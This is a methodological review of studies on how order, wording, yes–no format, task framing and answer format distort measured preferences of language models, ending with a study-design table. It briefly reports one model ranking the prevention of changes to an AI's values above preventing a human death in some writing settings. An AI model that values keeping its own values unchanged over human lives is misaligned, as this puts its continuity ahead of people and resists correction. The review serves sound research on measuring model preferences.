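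A systematic shift that adds a fixed amount to the utility gap between two options, as some position biases do, can reverse a close preference but changes only the strength of a lopsided one. To detect any systematic shift, the researcher has to vary whatever causes it.

### Order and wording when no answer is right

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had several fairly small models choose between two first names, two numbers or two fictional cities. They showed every pair in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question.

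Order effects depended on the model and on the items. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time and the first of two numbers 63%. GPT-5 Mini had almost no order effect on names or numbers but picked the first of two cities only 39% of the time.

Haiku chose the first name 82% of the time, so moving a name from second place to first raised its chance of winning by 64 percentage points on average. This limits how strong a preference can appear after counterbalancing. For a pair with a 64-point order effect, the better name's win rate averaged over both orders can't exceed 68%, even if the model always picks that name when it comes first.

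The 50 questions were paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", but for some features of the items, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured items with the feature under some wordings and items without it under others. When one paraphrase asked which item it would put first, the model overwhelmingly picked the one that comes first in the alphabet or on the number line. For numbers, its answers to this question were the most consistent, but they reflected sorting order rather than preference. Reversing 0.2% of them would make them all fit one ordering, whereas a third of the answers would have needed reversing when the question was which number the model "personally" fancied.

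Blumer and colleagues also split the variance in the answers by source. Differences between wordings made up 1% to 20% of it, depending on the model and the items, and a remainder they label noise made up 51% to 92%. But they asked about each pair only once per wording and order, so the remainder also includes any effect a particular wording has on a particular pair. More sampling wouldn't remove that effect, but researchers could separate it from sampling noise if they collected at least two answers for each combination of pair, wording and order.

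### Smaller effects on questions with right answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge four times, placing every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D. When the models answered directly, without examples, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek-V4, the gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5 when the model was prompted to think step by step.

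They conclude that larger models are more robust and that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune, but the evidence on size comes mostly from the smallest model. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the gap was 4.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.8 for Qwen3-32B. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points.

These results are compatible with Haiku's strong order effect on names, because two baby names are often nearly tied, while a model that can identify the right answer clearly favours it.

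In this test the first option always had the label A, so position and label changed together. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated them by numbering long lists of candidates in reverse. The models still favoured candidates near the front, so position mattered more than the number. But Didenko and colleagues cite a finding that the answers of older models such as GPT-3.5 depended more on the letter than on the position.

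*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects and no effect from which letter stood for which verdict. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 points when restating its view openly, but the last-listed option by 23.3 points in yes–no questions. A correction estimated in one format could therefore make answers in another format worse.

### Taking a yes-or-no answer apart

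A model may answer "yes" because that is its verdict, because it favors the word, or because "yes" was listed first, as it often is. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) set out to separate these influences by collecting about 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some of them tested at several reasoning settings.

Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others whether it opposed the same course. Let $d$ be the probability of endorsing the course when that takes a "yes", minus the probability when it takes a "no". Without bias, $d$ is zero. Measuring it with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first gives

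$$\text{word effect} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}}+d_{\text{no first}}}{2},\qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}}-d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d$ was −0.91 with "yes" first, meaning that the model endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required answering "yes" rather than "no". The word effect accounted for 70 of those points and the position effect for 21.

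GPT-5.6 Luna would pass this test, because its $d$ of −0.08 is within sampling error of zero. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. With these labels, Luna leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on the same scale. In a yes–no question, a bias towards the word "no" may cancel this lean towards the affirmative verdict.

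These effects mostly reversed the answer in close dilemmas. When a model clearly favored one option, both forms of the question gave the same result. A small average effect can therefore mean that a model is robust, or only that few dilemmas were close for it. GPT-5.4 mini was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still had almost no word effect, so it probably is robust. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, and in Huang's fitted model its small average comes from large word and position effects in opposite directions.

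Reasoning helped less consistently here than in the knowledge test. It moved Sonnet 4.5's $d$ closer to zero by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning removed most of the position effect but left the word effect in place.

### The same question inside a different task

Researchers usually ask about preferences without giving the model any other task, while many users ask for an article or an essay. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the surrounding task changes a model's answers. They had five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 15 countries in five settings: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and a setting with no writing task. One line before the options named the task, and another after them told the model to reason within it. Each model answered 126,000 prompts (105 pairs of countries × 6 questions × 5 settings × 2 orders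 × 20 repeats).

To separate the effect of the setting from sampling noise, each test compared how often each country won within each pair of countries under two settings, then pooled the evidence from all 105 pairs. Sampling noise alone would make about 5% of these tests significant, but 37% of the 300 tests were, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because each test adds up shifts across pairs, opposite shifts can cancel, so 37% may underestimate how often the setting changes a model's answers.

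For Llama 3.3 70B, the setting mattered more than the wording, as it did with temperature. Paraphrasing had a significant effect in only 3 of 30 tests, though 30 tests are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

They measured how far the rankings moved by comparing the average position of the Global North's countries with that of the Global South's. With seven countries in one group and eight in the other, this gap can reach 7.5 places either way. It varied by 1.9 places on average across settings for subjective questions, such as which country has cooler people, but by only 0.4 for democracy and life expectancy. Relative to its own average, every model ranked the South higher when writing a video script and the North higher when it had no task. Leaving out the task therefore doesn't give a neutral baseline.

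Trhlik and colleagues also fitted Thurstonian utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Some of these changes reversed a preference. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

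Ratios between utilities were less stable than the rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Sampling noise must account for some of this spread, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the setting has no effect.

### Short, long and structured answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared two ways of inferring which values a model favours. They gave five small open-weight models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of your hospitality. In the short format, the model chose an action, and the values behind that action gained points. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those reflecting its most preferred values, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

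The two rankings of values correlated only weakly, as did the rankings from long answers with different numbers of arguments. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly improved the agreement.

A weak correlation between formats can come from random error as well as from a real difference between them. If each format correlates at 0.5 with a repeat of itself, the correlation between the two can't be expected to exceed 0.5, even if both measure the same preferences. Repeated sampling shows how high the correlation could have been. Nair and Wang compared repeated long answers and found that OLMo, one of the models with weak agreement between formats, also agreed poorly with itself.

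Another experiment changed only the format of the reply. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks, from writing a poem to planning sabotage, either in free text or in a structured format that required them to name one option. A Bradley–Terry model gave each task a score, with "do nothing" fixed at zero. Every task's score had the same sign in both formats, so the format did not change whether a model preferred the task to doing nothing, but it substantially changed the strength of some preferences.

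But the conditions differed in more than format. In free text, the models could reason before answering, and they often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left less data on those tasks.

### Choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, each with one gamble that offered a good chance of a modest prize and one that offered a smaller chance of a larger prize. In separate conversations, each model chose between the gambles and named a selling price for each, answering every question ten times.

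Let $c$ be the probability that a model chooses the safer gamble and $v$ the probability that it gives that gamble the higher price. A randomly selected choice and a randomly selected pair of prices then disagree with probability

$$c(1-v)+(1-c)v$$

In the main format, this inconsistency averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Two coin flips would disagree 50% of the time, so these rates alone don't rule out random answering. The formula's two terms are more informative. At the lowest settings, the first term (choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher) was 38.9%, and the second (the reverse) was 9.5%. Their difference equals $c-v$, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest settings, the difference was still 20 points. The models rarely contradicted themselves when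 one gamble was better in every respect.

More sampling won't remove the difference between choices and prices, but the two may differ only in how strongly they favour the same gamble. If a model chose the safer gamble 82% of the time ($c$) and priced it higher 52.5% of the time ($v$) in every pair, the two terms would be almost exactly 38.9% and 9.5%, yet the model would favour the safer gamble by both methods, with noisier prices than choices. In a true reversal, $c$ is above one half and $v$ is below it. Ten answers per question are too few to establish a true reversal for individual pairs, since it takes about 1,080 independent comparisons to tell 52.5% from 50% with 95% reliability.

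*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) raises the same issue about people. Under its basic assumptions about noise, a person with stable preferences must have both probabilities on the same side of one half, but the two can differ. Groups can show more combinations because their members differ. In two collections totalling 747 experiments, 70% to 80% showed more caution in choices than in prices, yet 80% to 90% were consistent with stable preferences plus noise and differences between people.

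Where the same people had answered both choice and valuation questions, a stricter analysis rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. But people were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in only about half the groups. Choices and valuations therefore seem to differ, though not always in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

### A ranking that doesn't improve the work

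A model's choices can also be consistent without affecting what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average.

They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. Language model judges compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing the promised outcome.

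Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a significant advantage. The models could do better work, though, and the judges could detect it. Work done with an added instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons, a significant effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.

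Consequences also had some effect. Models chose work for harmful causes over work with no stated cause in only 40.5% of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman selected causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result may reflect that training rather than the utilities.

The result is good evidence against treating a stable ranking as a goal the model works towards in other tasks. The ranking still counts as a preference if we define a preference as Wang and colleagues do, as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Their 20 models also had consistent preferences between tasks they then had to carry out, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. But Wang and colleagues measured these preferences from choices too, and didn't test effort. A lack of extra effort doesn't prove a lack of preference, since people can prefer one charity to another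 and still write equally good grant applications for both.

### When answers ought to change

Some of these shifts may be appropriate. Wu and Xiao distinguish changes to a prompt that carry information from changes that don't. A patient's test results can justify a different choice, but the order in which a prompt describes two patients can't, because it gives no information about their health.

The display of information can also mislead. When Wu and Xiao showed categories as "level 1" to "level 4" instead of arbitrary codes, the four models relied on them 5 to 17 points more, although the categories said nothing about the patients' risk. (For one model, the interval included zero.)

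By this standard, a different task can be a good reason for a different answer. The country with the best vibes for a light-hearted video may not be the best one for a news article. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the setting changes a model's preferences or its inference about what the user wants. Shifts in answers about life expectancy are harder to justify, because a country's life expectancy is the same whatever the user is writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about it still differed significantly in six of ten comparisons between settings.

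Many psychologists have concluded from human preference reversals that people construct preferences when asked, instead of consulting a fixed list. If so, language models aren't unusual in this respect. A researcher still can't assume that a preference measured with one kind of question will hold for another.

### Where to spend the queries

With a fixed budget, each repeat of a question leaves room for one fewer variation of it. Didenko and colleagues review a comparison in which GPT-4, judging other models' answers, agreed with human judges 60.9% of the time when the whole budget was used for repeats and 62.5% when part of it was used to swap the order of the answers. They also cite an analysis in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, where 1 is perfect.

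Researchers can ask for free-text answers instead of correcting for the effects of a yes–no format. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify 23,035 such replies. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and the views derived from their classifications correlated at about 0.87 with the numerical ratings given by the models that wrote the replies.

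The studies support a different design for each kind of shift:

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Order or label | Both orders equally often, with labels assigned independently of position | The average and the difference between orders |
| Wording | Several wordings, each in both orders, with at least two answers per combination | How many wordings favour each option |
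| Yes–no format | "Approve" and "oppose", then neutral labels or free text | Word, position and verdict effects separately |
| Surrounding task | The tasks for which people will use the model | A ranking for each task |
| Choice or price | Both methods for every pair, with enough repeats to find each majority | The pairs on which the majorities conflict |
| Choice or effort | High- and low-ranked rewards, plus a direct instruction to try harder | The effect of the reward beside that of the instruction |

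An overall average is useful only if the researcher chose conditions that match those of interest. If the parrot wins 70% of the time in one setting and 40% in another, an average of 55% describes neither setting. Comparisons between models may be more stable than the scores. When Didenko and colleagues changed the model's role, the topic or the language, scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' rankings still agreed much more than they would by chance.
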